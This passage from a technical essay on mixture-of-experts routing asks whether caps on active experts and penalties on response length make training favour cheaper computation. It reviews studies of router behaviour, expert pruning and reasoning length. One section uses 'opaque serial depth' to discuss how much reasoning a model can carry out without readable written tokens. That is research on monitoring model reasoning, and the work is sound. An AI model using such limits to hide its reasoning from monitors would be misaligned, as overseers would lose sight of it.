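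The entmax model kept both experts because its router learned scores that lie close together. In 99% of cases, the gap between the top two was below about 1.45, well short of the 2 at which entmax drops the second expert. The softmax router's scores were more than twice as spread out, and 7.8% of its gaps were 2 or more. Some of this difference may arise because the functions turn the same gap into different weights. If no third expert has a positive weight, the second expert gets a quarter of the total at a gap of 1.10 under softmax, 0.73 under entmax, 0.63 under normmax and 0.50 under sparsemax. A router therefore needs smaller gaps with the sparse functions to produce the same mixture, so the smaller entmax gaps don't establish that training shrank the scores in order to keep the second expert. Brogueira and colleagues describe the learned scores but do not identify what in training made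 them smaller.

Given the same scores, sparsemax and normmax drop the second expert on exactly the same tokens, so the difference between 6.9% and 21.3% must come from the scores that the two routers learned. The median gap was 0.40 with sparsemax and 0.61 with normmax. Both models had the same computation available and saved the same amount by dropping an expert, so a preference for less computation does not explain why one dropped the second expert three times as often.

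### Why prediction loss can remove an expert

Prediction loss alone can drive an expert's weight to zero. Suppose two experts, A and B, output 1 and 3 on some token, and the best output is 1. If A has a weight of 0.75 and B has 0.25, the layer produces 1.5, and the loss (half the squared error) is 0.125. Moving all the weight to A reduces the loss to zero. B would drop out even if it used no computation, because its output is unhelpful here.

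Once B has dropped out, the functions make it hard to bring back. With sparsemax, the weights are 1 and 0 whether the gap is 1.1 or 3, so a small change in either score doesn't affect the output, and the router receives no gradient through the weights for that token. If B later became useful for the token, the loss on that token could not raise B's score, though updates from other tokens could, because all tokens share the router's parameters. Brogueira and colleagues found that the gaps of the sparsemax and normmax routers cluster near 1, which they consider consistent with this effect. Some tokens may therefore have only one contributing expert because their gap once crossed the threshold and no later update brought it back.

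The load-balancing loss also affects how many experts contribute, even though it has nothing to do with computation. The researchers retrained the smaller entmax and sparsemax models with a balancing loss calculated from softmax probabilities, but still mixed the experts with the sparse functions. The share of tokens with one contributing expert fell from 0.30% to 0.08% for entmax and from 9.6% to 7.9% for sparsemax. In both models, the load on the experts became less even.

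The share of tokens with only one contributing expert also varied by layer. In the larger normmax model, it was 54% in the first expert layer, compared with 12%, 11% and 7% in the three later ones. With sparsemax, it was 19% in the first and at most 4% in the others. The first layer was also the only one where normmax's typical gap exceeded 1. The experiments do not show whether that gap was large because a second expert had little to add, so the pattern may not mean that early layers need less computation.

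### Running more experts than the model trained with

The softmax model, whose two experts always contribute, had a lower validation loss than any of the sparse functions at both sizes, but the differences at 1 billion parameters were only 0.008 to 0.012. With only one training run per function, differences this small do not establish a ranking. They suggest that dropping the second expert on a fifth of tokens neither helped nor hurt much.

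Brogueira and colleagues then changed k in the trained models without any further training. Reducing it to 1 raised the loss by about 0.10 with every function, including normmax, so the second expert was useful on many of the tokens that still had one. Raising it to 8 had very different effects:

| Function | Experts contributing when k = 8 | Share of weight on the six added experts | Rise in loss from k = 2 |
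|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.0 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Entmax | 8.0 | 34% | 0.25 |
| Normmax | 5.1 | 21% | 0.06 |
| Sparsemax | 4.3 | 15% | 0.02 |

The third column is an estimate based on the average probability that each router gives its top two and top eight experts. The softmax router gives its top two experts 34% of the probability and its top eight 58%. After rescaling, the original two have about 58% of the weight, and the other 42% goes to six experts that never contributed alongside them on that token. The sparsemax router gives its top two experts 85% of the probability, so the added experts can get at most 15%.

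This makes the sparsemax model robust to a larger k, but doesn't show that it avoids computation. When eight experts were available, it used 4.3 on average, more than twice as many as in training, and its loss still rose slightly. The more weight a model put on the added experts, the more its loss rose. The simplest explanation is that the added experts disturb a mixture that was trained with two, and disturb it less when their weights are small.

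### Contributing and running

An expert contributes to a layer's output only if its weight is above zero, but it can execute its multiplications even when its weight is zero. In a top-2 layer with sparsemax, one of the two selected experts can have zero weight. Unless the software checks for this, that expert still processes the token in full, and the layer then multiplies its output by zero. *Sparse Text Diffusion under Dual Budgets* (2026) makes the same distinction between the selected set, which determines which experts execute, and the weights, which determine how the layer combines their outputs. Brogueira and colleagues did not measure how much computation their models saved, and they caution that their counts measure only participation.

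Even software that skips every expert with zero weight would save little computation. The normmax model averaged 1.79 contributing experts out of 2, so it could avoid at most 11% of its expert evaluations, and the sparsemax model about 3%. The time saved might be smaller still, because skipping zero-weight experts makes the load on normmax's experts less even.

Saved computation can't have caused the normmax model's zero weights, because every training step would be identical, apart from rounding, whether the software ran the zero-weight experts or skipped them. The outputs would be the same, an expert with zero weight would receive no gradient either way, and the balancing loss can count selections the same way in both cases.

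A speed prior could still arise by accident if some weighting function reliably led models to use fewer experts. But the share of tokens with only one contributing expert ranged from 0.05% to 21% among functions that all allow it, so any such effect depends heavily on the choice of function. It cannot occur in the usual design, which uses softmax and a fixed k.

### Top-p routing

Top-p routing lets the number of running experts vary, so fewer experts do mean less computation. The router ranks the experts by probability and adds them one at a time until their probabilities sum to at least p, a threshold that the designer chooses. If $p_{(1)}$ is the highest probability, $p_{(2)}$ the next and so on, the number of experts that run on a token is

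$$t = \min\Bigl\{\,j : p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(j)} \ge p\,\Bigr\}$$

With p = 0.7, the model runs only one expert for a token with expert probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, but three for a token with four equal probabilities.

The number of experts that run depends on how far apart the router's scores are, as well as on their ranking. Suppose the scores of four experts are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the first a probability of 0.475 and each of the others 0.175, so three run. If all the scores double, the first expert's probability rises to 0.71 and it runs alone, although the ranking is the same. Router scores often spread out during training, and anything that spreads them reduces the number of experts that run.

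Huang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Harder Tasks Need More Experts*, were concerned about the opposite outcome. A router could spread its probability over many experts and so run more of them to improve its predictions, which they describe as a way for the model to "cheat". At p = 0.5, for instance, a router with equal probabilities would run half of all the experts. This is what the scarcity argument predicts when extra experts are useful and free. To prevent it, they added a loss equal to the entropy of the router's probabilities:

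$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one expert has all the probability and highest when all experts have equal shares. Minimizing entropy therefore concentrates the probability on fewer experts, which tends to reduce how many the model uses.

Entropy is only a rough proxy for the number of experts a token uses. Take a layer with 16 experts and p = 0.4, and suppose each token spreads its leftover probability evenly. A token that gives one expert a probability of 0.41 uses one expert and has an entropy of about 2.27. A token that gives two experts 0.39 each uses two but has a lower entropy, about 1.65. The penalty is also very small. With a coefficient of 0.0001, it adds at most 0.00028 to the loss per layer for 16 experts, but it pushes in the same direction at every step.

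Their model had 24 layers with 16 experts each, p = 0.4 and 3.5 billion parameters in total. A router that gave every expert equal probability would have run seven experts. During training, the average number of experts run fell below two after 60 billion tokens and ended at 1.82 after 100 billion. The model averaged 42.3% over five tasks, compared with 41.6% for a model that always ran two experts.

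This decline cannot show what prediction loss would do alone, because the entropy loss was pushing the number of experts down throughout. The same applies to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which reports a similar decline in a smaller model with the same entropy coefficient. In *THOR-MoE*, Liang, Meng and Zhou (2025) also kept the entropy loss in a top-p translation model, for the same reason and with the same coefficient of 0.0001. Designers evidently do not rely on the router to limit the number of experts without this loss.

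Huang, An and colleagues argue that their model uses more computation on harder inputs. It ran 1.87 experts per token on a set of difficult reasoning problems and between 1.72 and 1.76 on four other sets. It also ran more on fragments such as "tr", which can begin many words, than on complete words such as "that". But these differences may reflect uncertainty about which expert to choose. Because "tr" could become "tree" or "trouble", the router may spread its probability over several experts, and top-p routing then runs them all, whether or not the token needs more computation.

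The lowest layer used up to four experts per token and the highest only one. Brogueira and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with normmax dropping the second expert most often in the first expert layer. Huang, An and colleagues suggest that using more experts in the lower layers produces better early representations and that using fewer at the top prevents the model from "overthinking". The models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but if early layers generally needed more computation than later ones, or generally needed less, the two studies should have agreed.

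### A top-p router without an added penalty

Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, come closer to isolating the effect of prediction loss. They trained small models with four experts and p = 0.7 to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly generated data source built from a transformer. The only training loss named in the paper is the root mean squared error of the predictions, with no entropy or load-balancing loss.

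The models still came to use few experts. Across all twelve configurations, the average number of experts used per test input was between about 1.2 and 1.6 with the smallest training set and between 1.03 and 1.17 with the largest. In one configuration, the average fell from 1.21 with 8,000 training examples to 1.03 with 800,000, so at most 3% of test inputs used more than one expert with 800,000 examples. In another, it fell from 1.37 to 1.07.

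These figures compare separate models trained on different amounts of data, so they do not show how the number changes during training. Every model passed through its data 50 times in batches of 1,024, so models with more data also trained for more steps, from about 400 for the smallest training set to about 39,000 for the largest. The router may have become sharper because it saw more varied data or because it trained for about a hundred times as many steps. Ghosh and colleagues mention both sharpening and the fixed number of passes as possible reasons for the fall, but decline to attribute it to either. Each point also comes from a single run.

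Neither explanation requires a preference for less computation. If one expert predicts best in each region of the input, the loss falls as the router learns to tell the regions apart and give more weight to the right expert. That expert's probability then passes 0.7, and the others stop running. As with zero weights, training would proceed identically if the hardware ran the excluded experts and discarded their outputs. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that in top-k layers, for given parameters, the loss on a token depends only on its route, and the unselected experts contribute nothing.

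Rescaling the weights may also have helped keep the number low. An input that uses only one expert gives the router no gradient, as in ordinary routing with k = 1, so it can start using more only if updates from other inputs change the router. This can't be the full explanation, because the routers became much sharper than the threshold requires. In the configuration that ended at 1.03 experts, the average entropy was 0.020, while a probability of 0.7 on one expert and 0.3 on another gives 0.61. Scores must have kept spreading apart on inputs that already used one expert, presumably because of updates from inputs that still used several. Huang, An and colleagues did not rescale, so in their model the prediction loss could still raise or lower the weight of an expert that ran alone.

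Top-p routers do not always end up with so few experts. *DTop-p MoE* (2025) describes language models with 64 experts per layer and compares top-p routing with a top-k model that ran eight. With p = 0.40, the top-p model ran more than 12 experts for most of training and performed slightly better than the top-k model. With p = 0.35, it ran more than eight and performed about the same. The paper calls the number of experts unpredictable and warns that a badly chosen threshold can activate enough of them late in training to exhaust the hardware's memory. Equal probabilities would have required 26 experts at p = 0.40, so these routers had also concentrated probability on fewer experts. But they still ran more experts than the top-k model, which a general preference for less computation gives no reason to expect.

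Without a penalty, ReMoE's router tended to exceed its budget. Its ReLU weights are independent, whereas softmax, sparsemax, entmax and normmax produce weights that sum to one, so giving weight to a mediocre expert leaves less for a good one. This competition exists even when computation is free, and it can remove an expert that adds little, regardless of how much computation that expert needs.

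## Whether the budget is scarce

The scarcity argument holds only if the budget is full, meaning that using another expert would lower the loss. The most direct test is to train models that differ only in k, with the same number and size of experts. The large study by Li and colleagues cannot provide this test, because they kept the active parameters constant by making the experts smaller as k rose.

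### What another expert is worth in training

Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026), in *HobbyLM*, report a suitable pair of runs. Their smallest language model has about 140 million parameters and 11 expert layers, each with 32 experts. After 3,000 training steps, the version with k = 4 had a validation loss of 3.6688 and the version with k = 8 had a loss of 3.6441. Dividing the difference by the number of added experts gives an estimate of the shadow price:

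$$-\frac{\Delta L}{\Delta k} = \frac{3.6688 - 3.6441}{8 - 4} \approx 0.006$$

One unit of k here means one more expert in each of the 11 layers, or about 3.2 million more active parameters.

The estimate is an average, and the reduction in loss from each additional expert probably shrinks as k rises. If every doubling of k lowered the loss by the same amount, the loss would fall at a rate of about 0.009 per expert at k = 4 and 0.0045 at k = 8. A power law fitted to the two losses has an exponent of about 0.01, a fifth of the value in the earlier illustrative model. Diverting 0.1% of the expert computation, the share in Carlsmith's example, would then raise the loss by about 0.00004.

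Ganesan and colleagues ran each version once and give no error bars. The difference is probably real, because swapping one scoring function for another changed the loss by only 0.001, and Li and colleagues found that loss barely varied across five random seeds in their own models. But the runs were short. They covered about 0.8 billion tokens if they used the 262,144-token batch for which Ganesan and colleagues give their base learning rates, compared with 10 billion for the finished model. The difference could be larger or smaller after full training.

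The estimate also mixes two effects of a larger k. With k = 8, each of the 32 experts processes a quarter of the tokens on average, and with k = 4 only an eighth. Each expert in the k = 8 model therefore trained on about twice as many tokens. Some of the gain may come from better-trained experts rather than more computation per token, and this effect could be large in such a short run.

Storage seems to have been scarcer than computation in this model. With k = 4, halving the number of experts from 32 to 16 raised the loss by 0.048, almost twice as much as doubling k lowered it. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. Its models with 256 experts reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 12.57 when k rose from 1 to 4 during training, and 12.88 when k rose only to 2. The difference in loss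 is 0.024, or 0.012 per additional active expert. Halving the number of experts while k still rose to 4 raised the loss by only 0.014.

The k = 2 result comes from a single run in which 16% of the experts had fallen out of use. About 215 remained in use. The smaller model that had a lower loss had only 128 experts, so the unused experts alone probably don't explain the difference. In both studies, another expert lowered the loss, but the results differ on whether computation or storage was scarcer.

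Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, tested a wider range of values in models trained on 125 billion tokens. The models had 16 layers, between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and k set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. Expert size depended only on model width, so k varied independently of expert size. Training and validation loss fell steadily as either active or total parameters increased, which suggests that the models could still benefit from more computation.

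They also found that training loss understates the value of computation for reasoning. Among models with the same training loss, those with a larger k scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a variant of it. Scores on factual questions depended almost entirely on training loss. The advantage in mathematics remained when they compared models with the same number of training tokens per stored parameter.

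This finding does not raise the shadow price relevant to the scarcity argument. Gradient descent responds to the training loss, so a benefit that appears only on a later test does not train the model to save computation for it. The shadow price might be higher in a later stage of training that rewards correct answers to math problems.

The cap's implicit penalty on computation can also disappear, if a larger k would not improve the model. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's error on new data. One term falls as k rises, because the model can represent more complicated functions. Other terms rise with k, because a model with more active parameters needs more data to fit them well. The k that minimizes the bound grows as a power of the amount of data. If the exponent is one half, for example, four times as much data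 doubles this k. This is a worst-case bound, so real models may gain from additional experts beyond that point.

In a small model for tracking bicycles, a budget of two active experts may be enough. *MoE-Based Learned Inertial Odometry for Bicycle Localization* (2025) compares values of k in a network with eight experts and about 7 million parameters. Two active experts gave better accuracy than one, but adding a third reduced one measure of position error and increased another.

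### Running fewer experts than the model trained with

Training a large model several times takes a lot of compute, so researchers often lower k in a finished model instead. The reduced model is one of the models that the smaller budget allows, so the best model with that budget must do at least as well. If the original model is close to the best for its own budget, skipping experts therefore raises the loss at least as much as a smaller budget alone would. A small rise suggests that the budget is not very scarce, but a large rise doesn't establish that it is.

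Steimle, Elsken and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Skip the Baseline*, tested two models that normally run eight experts per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They compared two approaches: lowering k equally for every token, and deciding token by token which experts to skip. For the second approach, they used four existing methods:

- NAEE skips the lowest-ranked experts if their combined weight is a small enough share of the total.
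- DiEP also considers how similar an expert's outputs are to those of the top expert.
- MoDES multiplies each expert's probability by a measure of the layer's importance and skips the expert if the product is too low.
- Ada-K trains a small network to predict how many experts a token needs, with a penalty for each one.

Lowering k from eight to six caused only a small loss of quality. As k fell further, multiple-choice scores declined gradually, but GSM8K scores collapsed below about two experts per token for Qwen3 and three for Gemma4. At around one expert per token, the models lost 50% to 65% of their average score over four benchmarks. None of the skipping methods consistently did better than lowering k for every token, and their largest advantage was about 2.6 percentage points. If some text tokens have much more spare computation than others, these methods don't find them well.

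Image tokens could do without far more of their experts. In a related model that processes both images and text, Steimle and colleagues kept eight experts for each text token but ran only one for each image token. This reduced the number of experts run by 85% overall and lowered the average score on six benchmarks by about 4.1%. Running no routed experts for image tokens lowered the average by 19.1%, and running only one expert for each text and image token lowered it by more than 30%.

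The training objective helps explain this. Steimle and colleagues note that training such a model uses no prediction loss on image tokens, so an expert's computation on an image token matters only if it helps predict later text. In the last layer, the output for an image token can affect only the prediction of the next token. If that next token is also part of the image, no term in the loss depends on the output. The expert's computation then has zero value for training, but top-k routing still runs k experts on the image token.

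Some of the damage from skipping experts comes from a change in the scale of the layer's output rather than from lost computation. If the top four of eight experts had 60% of the weight, removing the other four and rescaling the weights to sum to one would make each remaining weight about 1.67 times as large. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a smaller k consistently increases the scale and variance of the layer's output. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

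Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, separated this effect from the loss of computation. They ran the top $k_1$ experts but divided their probabilities by the combined probability of the top $k_2$:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k_2} p_j} \qquad \text{for each } i \text{ in the top } k_1$$

Ordinary rescaling sets $k_2 = k_1$. A larger $k_2$ makes the weights smaller without running any more experts.

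They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, halving the active experts from eight to four lowered accuracy by 4.65 points with ordinary rescaling, but by only 0.35 points with $k_2 = 16$. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, halving them from the usual ten to five lowered accuracy by 2.10 points with ordinary rescaling and 0.55 with $k_2 = 10$. Most of the accuracy lost with ordinary rescaling on this test therefore came from the size of the weights rather than from losing the experts. With 2,000 questions, though, the test can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more, so the true loss from skipping experts could be somewhat larger than measured.

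Pre-training also does not optimize for MMLU accuracy. In the smaller model, perplexity on ordinary text was lowest at $k_2 = 8$, but MMLU accuracy was 1.10 points lower there than at $k_2 = 16$, where it was highest. A nearly unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the training loss would be unchanged.

Other studies support the idea that models adapt to their training budget. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) found that image models generally improved with a larger k in pre-training, but lost this benefit when fine-tuning used only one expert. The paper suggests that these models had learned to combine the outputs of several experts. Raising k after training is no better a measure of how much the budget constrains a model. When Nakamura and colleagues raised k in a model trained at k = 2, its accuracy sometimes rose for single answers, but the original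 k was best when they took a majority vote over many answers.

Further training lets a model adapt to a smaller budget, which brings the comparison closer to the definition of a shadow price. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) does this by training a model with fewer active experts to imitate the original. If the new model matched both the original's loss and its benchmark scores, that would be strong evidence of slack.

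### Removing experts without reducing computation

Pruning removes experts from the model permanently. If k stays the same, a token that would have used a pruned expert goes to the next expert in the router's ranking, so it uses as much computation as before. Chen and Yao's smaller model, which has 256 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer, illustrates the difference between removing experts and reducing the computation per token.

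| | Original model | Half the routed experts pruned | k lowered from 8 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts stored per layer | 256 | 128 | 256 |
| Parameters stored in routed experts | 32.2 billion | 16.1 billion | 32.2 billion |
| Routed experts run per token | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Active expert parameters, including shared experts | 1.13 billion | 1.13 billion | 0.63 billion |

Successful pruning is therefore evidence of spare storage rather than spare computation. Because many of its experts do similar work, a model might lose half of them without much harm and still need all eight active experts on each token.

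*REAP the Experts* (2025) prunes the experts that contribute least to a layer's output and reports that models keep high accuracy on many text-generation tasks. Chen and Yao describe its results as nearly lossless with half the experts removed. *AIMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only an expert's own parameters. It divides their average absolute value by their root mean square and prunes the experts with the highest ratios. An expert with the four parameters 2, 0, 0 and 0 has a ratio of 0.5, while one with 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a ratio of 1, so *AIMER* would prune the second expert first.

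Liu and colleagues pruned 25% or 50% of the experts from five models without retraining them or changing k. Across 16 benchmarks, their rule had the best average rank of the pruning methods on four models and tied for best on the fifth. This ranking compares only pruned models, so it does not measure how much performance the models lost through pruning.

Which experts are pruned also depends on the text used to choose them. Liu and colleagues applied the REAP rule to Qwen3-30B using different amounts of text, from 0.5 to 2.1 million tokens, all from the same web collection. About half the benchmark scores changed substantially, some improving and others worsening. Chen and Yao found a larger effect between different kinds of text, since an expert that looks redundant on one kind can be heavily used on another. The half of the experts that their model used most on Wikipedia text accounted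 for only 38% of its routing on code, compared with 81% for the half it used most on code.

### From removable to slack

A model that scores almost the same with half as many experts may still need the others on some tokens, because an average score doesn't show where the damage occurs. Suppose that removing an expert raises the average loss by 0.006, the increase estimated from HobbyLM. The loss might rise by 0.006 on every token, or by 0.6 on 1% of tokens and not at all on the others. In the second case, the expert would be slack on 99% of tokens, but removing it would lower the probability of the correct token by about 45% on the rest.

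The collapse on GSM8K is good evidence that small errors matter in long answers, but not that mathematical tokens need more experts than other tokens. The simpler explanation is that a written solution contains many steps, and one wrong number can spoil the answer. If a solution depends on 100 tokens and the model gets each right with a probability of 0.999, it finishes about 90% of solutions correctly, but only 37% if the probability is 0.99. Steimle and colleagues also required answers in an exact format, so a model that no longer followed the format could fail despite correct reasoning.

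Training can also respond to differences too small for a benchmark to detect, because a consistent push adds up over many steps. Suppose the random part of each step is 100 times as large as the consistent part and independent across steps. After T steps, the consistent part has grown by a factor of T, but the random part typically by only √T. The two are equal after 10,000 steps, and after 100,000 the consistent part is about three times as large. Real training is less tidy, since the gradient changes as the model learns. Still, computation that appears removable on a benchmark may carry a penalty large enough to affect what the model learns.

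Skipping experts also tests only whole experts, usually the ones the router ranks lowest for the token, so it can miss idle units inside the top-ranked expert. Even if the eighth expert has no measurable value, the model may be unable to move reasoning there from another expert, because each expert has its own parameters and gradient descent would have to learn the same computation again.

For ordinary text, the evidence fits a slightly scarce budget better than a completely slack one. Small models still improved when k increased during training, while large models lost little when k fell slightly after training. The clearest evidence of slack comes from image tokens, where the training objective explains why some computation has no use.

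### Cheap and expensive algorithms for the same task

Even when a budget is scarce, training may not find the algorithm that uses less of it. This happened with storage in the small language models that failed to merge their internal encodings. Testing for the same failure with computation would require giving a model a task that two known algorithms can solve, then varying k while keeping the number and size of the experts fixed. None of the studies of expert models described here does this.

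The comparison by Nakamura and colleagues comes closest, because it suggests that k affects how a model reaches a given loss. With k and width fixed, adding experts kept lowering the training loss and improving factual recall, but beyond a certain number of experts, the loss on GSM8K answers began to rise. One explanation is that models with a small k and many experts rely more on memorized answers, while those with a larger k do more computation. This would fit the earlier concern that expert layers favor lookup.

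There are other explanations. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that each expert sees too little data when the same tokens are spread over more experts. Two models with the same total loss may also have different strengths, with one better at predicting facts and the other at predicting mathematics. The researchers measured only losses and scores, so their results can't establish which kind of algorithm each model learned.

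Hubinger's example of spheres bouncing in a box could provide a more direct test. A researcher could let the spheres mix after training and see whether a model had learned the general rule or the neighbour rule. With 20 spheres, the general rule requires checking all 190 pairs, while the neighbour rule requires checking only 40 if each sphere has four neighbours.

The researcher would need to choose values of k large enough for either rule to fit, since a model without room for the longer rule cannot learn it. The number of stored experts would also have to be small enough that the models cannot simply memorize the training examples. The researcher could then train some models on the spheres alone and others on the spheres plus a second task that benefits from any spare computation. If the budget is only a cap, the second task should not change which rule the models learn. If scarcity penalizes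 computation, models with the second task should learn the neighbour rule more often, especially when k is small.

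## What the cap limits when a model can write more tokens

Top-k routing fixes the expert computation for each token but not the number of tokens a model writes. Many current language models answer hard questions by first writing out their reasoning, which can take thousands of tokens. Training can change the length of this reasoning, and therefore the total computation used for an answer, while k stays constant.

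### Computation per token and per answer

To process a token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition for most of its active parameters. A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore performs about 60 billion operations per token, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. With the same k, an answer of 100 tokens takes 6 trillion operations and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 600 trillion.

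A lower k does not guarantee less computation per answer. Suppose routed experts account for 20 of the 30 billion active parameters. Halving k reduces the computation from 60 to 40 billion operations per token, but if the model writes answers that are 50% longer, the total per answer stays the same.

A model can't choose how many tokens to process in pre-training, because the developers supply the text and the model makes one prediction at each position. The number of forward passes is therefore fixed, like k, which is why a penalty on every expert run had no gradient. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and its output determines their length. If a response has T tokens, the same penalty becomes λkT for each expert layer, and T depends on the parameters. Developers can therefore penalize computation without changing the router.

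Developers often train models to reason on mathematical problems. The model writes several responses to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. If only correctness counts, a correct response of 500 tokens earns the same reward as a correct response of 5,000. As in the cap view of top-k routing, the maximum response length limits computation, but using less than the maximum earns no extra reward.

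The training algorithm can still make length matter by accident. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for GRPO, a common algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. GRPO compares each response with the others for the same question and divides the resulting update by the number of tokens in the response. If a wrong response has a score of −1, each token receives −0.001 when the response has 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 when it has 10,000. The formula therefore discourages each token less when a wrong response is longer, and encourages each token more when a correct response is shorter.

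### What fits in one forward pass

Writing more tokens also allows longer chains of dependent steps. In a transformer, information from the last layers can return to the first layers only through a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations between points that a person can read. If written tokens count as readable, the count of operations restarts at each one.

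Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx \ell\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is the number of layers, d is the length of a token's vector and n is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithms come from adding the terms of each sum in pairs. With 48 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 48 × (48 + 17 + 17), or about 3,900. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth. Doubling k would add only about one step per layer, because there would be twice as many outputs to combine.

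If the model with 30 billion active parameters had these dimensions, its limits would be as follows.

| Tokens written | Operations | Longest chain of steps | Longest chain without a written token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 billion | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 100 | 6 trillion | 390,000 | 3,900 |
| 10,000 | 600 trillion | 39 million | 3,900 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also applied an automatic depth calculator to a model that runs eight of 64 experts per token in each layer. The model has 11.4 billion active parameters and 28 layers, and the calculator gives it a depth of at most 4,096. It gives 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model with a similar number of active parameters, and they conclude that expert models probably have lower depth. They used a 512-token text for the expert model and the maximum length for Gemma, but this explains little of the gap, because their hand-derived formula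 for Gemma 3 12B gives a depth only 128 lower for the shorter text. The expert model's small number of layers is a likelier explanation than its routing.

Expert models are not always shallow either. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 on the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an expert model, at 256,000 tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gives a bound of 14,856 for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has no experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has unusually high depth for its number of layers, which Sheffield and colleagues attribute to long chains of computations that use very few operations. They regard this as a flaw in their definition, but it shows that depth depends only loosely on the number of operations, which is what k limits.

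These figures are upper bounds set by the architecture, and a trained model may use much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary program can solve efficiently, such as planning a sequence of actions whose results are partly random. But such theorems describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't determine which mathematical question a particular model could answer in a single pass.

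Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have made computations longer mainly by having models write more. This weakens the scarcity argument for a model in reinforcement learning. If a computation doesn't fit into one forward pass, the model can continue it in the next, so freeing some operations within a pass is worth less than if the model had to answer immediately.

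Writing more tokens only partly substitutes for computation within a pass, because each token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the size in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a token can carry about 17 bits. Later passes can also use attention to read vectors from earlier ones, but only at the same stage of processing or a later one. A calculation that needs many intermediate numbers at once may therefore be hard to continue in text, and would still be limited by the computation available within a pass.

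### A price on tokens

A developer can make every token reduce the reward. In the notation of *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), slightly changed, training with a constant penalty maximizes

$$J(T) = \mathrm{Acc}(T) - \lambda T$$

where Acc(T) is the accuracy the model reaches with responses of T tokens. At the best length, the derivative of Acc(T) equals λ. Another token is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ. This is the condition for a fixed compute penalty, and with k constant, a penalty per token is also a penalty per expert run.

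*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment with a penalty of 0.005 per token on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model without experts. The model had already learned to write out solutions to school mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, its solutions became shorter and its accuracy on GSM8K fell. The last column subtracts the average penalty from the accuracy.

| Training steps | Average tokens | Accuracy | Accuracy minus penalty |
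|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 | 35.6% | 0.209 |

The model got much worse at mathematics, but its training reward rose. It used 49 fewer tokens and lost 18.3 points of accuracy, or about 0.37 points per token removed, while the penalty for each token was equivalent to losing 0.5 points. With a penalty a tenth as large, the same change would have lowered the reward.

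Many developers penalize length only in correct responses. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual reward as 1 − γT for a correct response of T tokens and zero for a wrong one. With γ = 0.0001, a correct response earns 0.9 at 1,000 tokens and 0.5 at 5,000. A wrong response earns zero at any length, so the formula gives the model no direct reason to stop early when it is failing.

Evidence from mixture-of-experts models is more limited. *Length Value Model* (2026) includes results for Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after reinforcement learning with a length penalty. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the average response fell from 6,595 to 5,599 tokens, and accuracy fell from 60.00% to 51.25%. Because k stayed at eight, the average number of expert runs per response fell from about 52,800 to 44,800 in each layer.

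The two measurements come from different protocols, so the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain. Steering the original model towards shorter responses, without retraining it, gave 54.17% accuracy at almost the same length. Some of the loss may therefore come from the training method rather than the missing tokens.

### Shorter responses without lower accuracy

Liu and colleagues argue that poor optimization causes much of the damage in such experiments. They used the simplest length penalty, which gives zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens, even a correct one. At the start of training, all 16 responses earned zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because all 16 were too long. GRPO provides no training signal on a question when all its responses earn the same reward. It also rescales the rewards for each question separately, which makes the updates unreliable when truncation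 adds noise.

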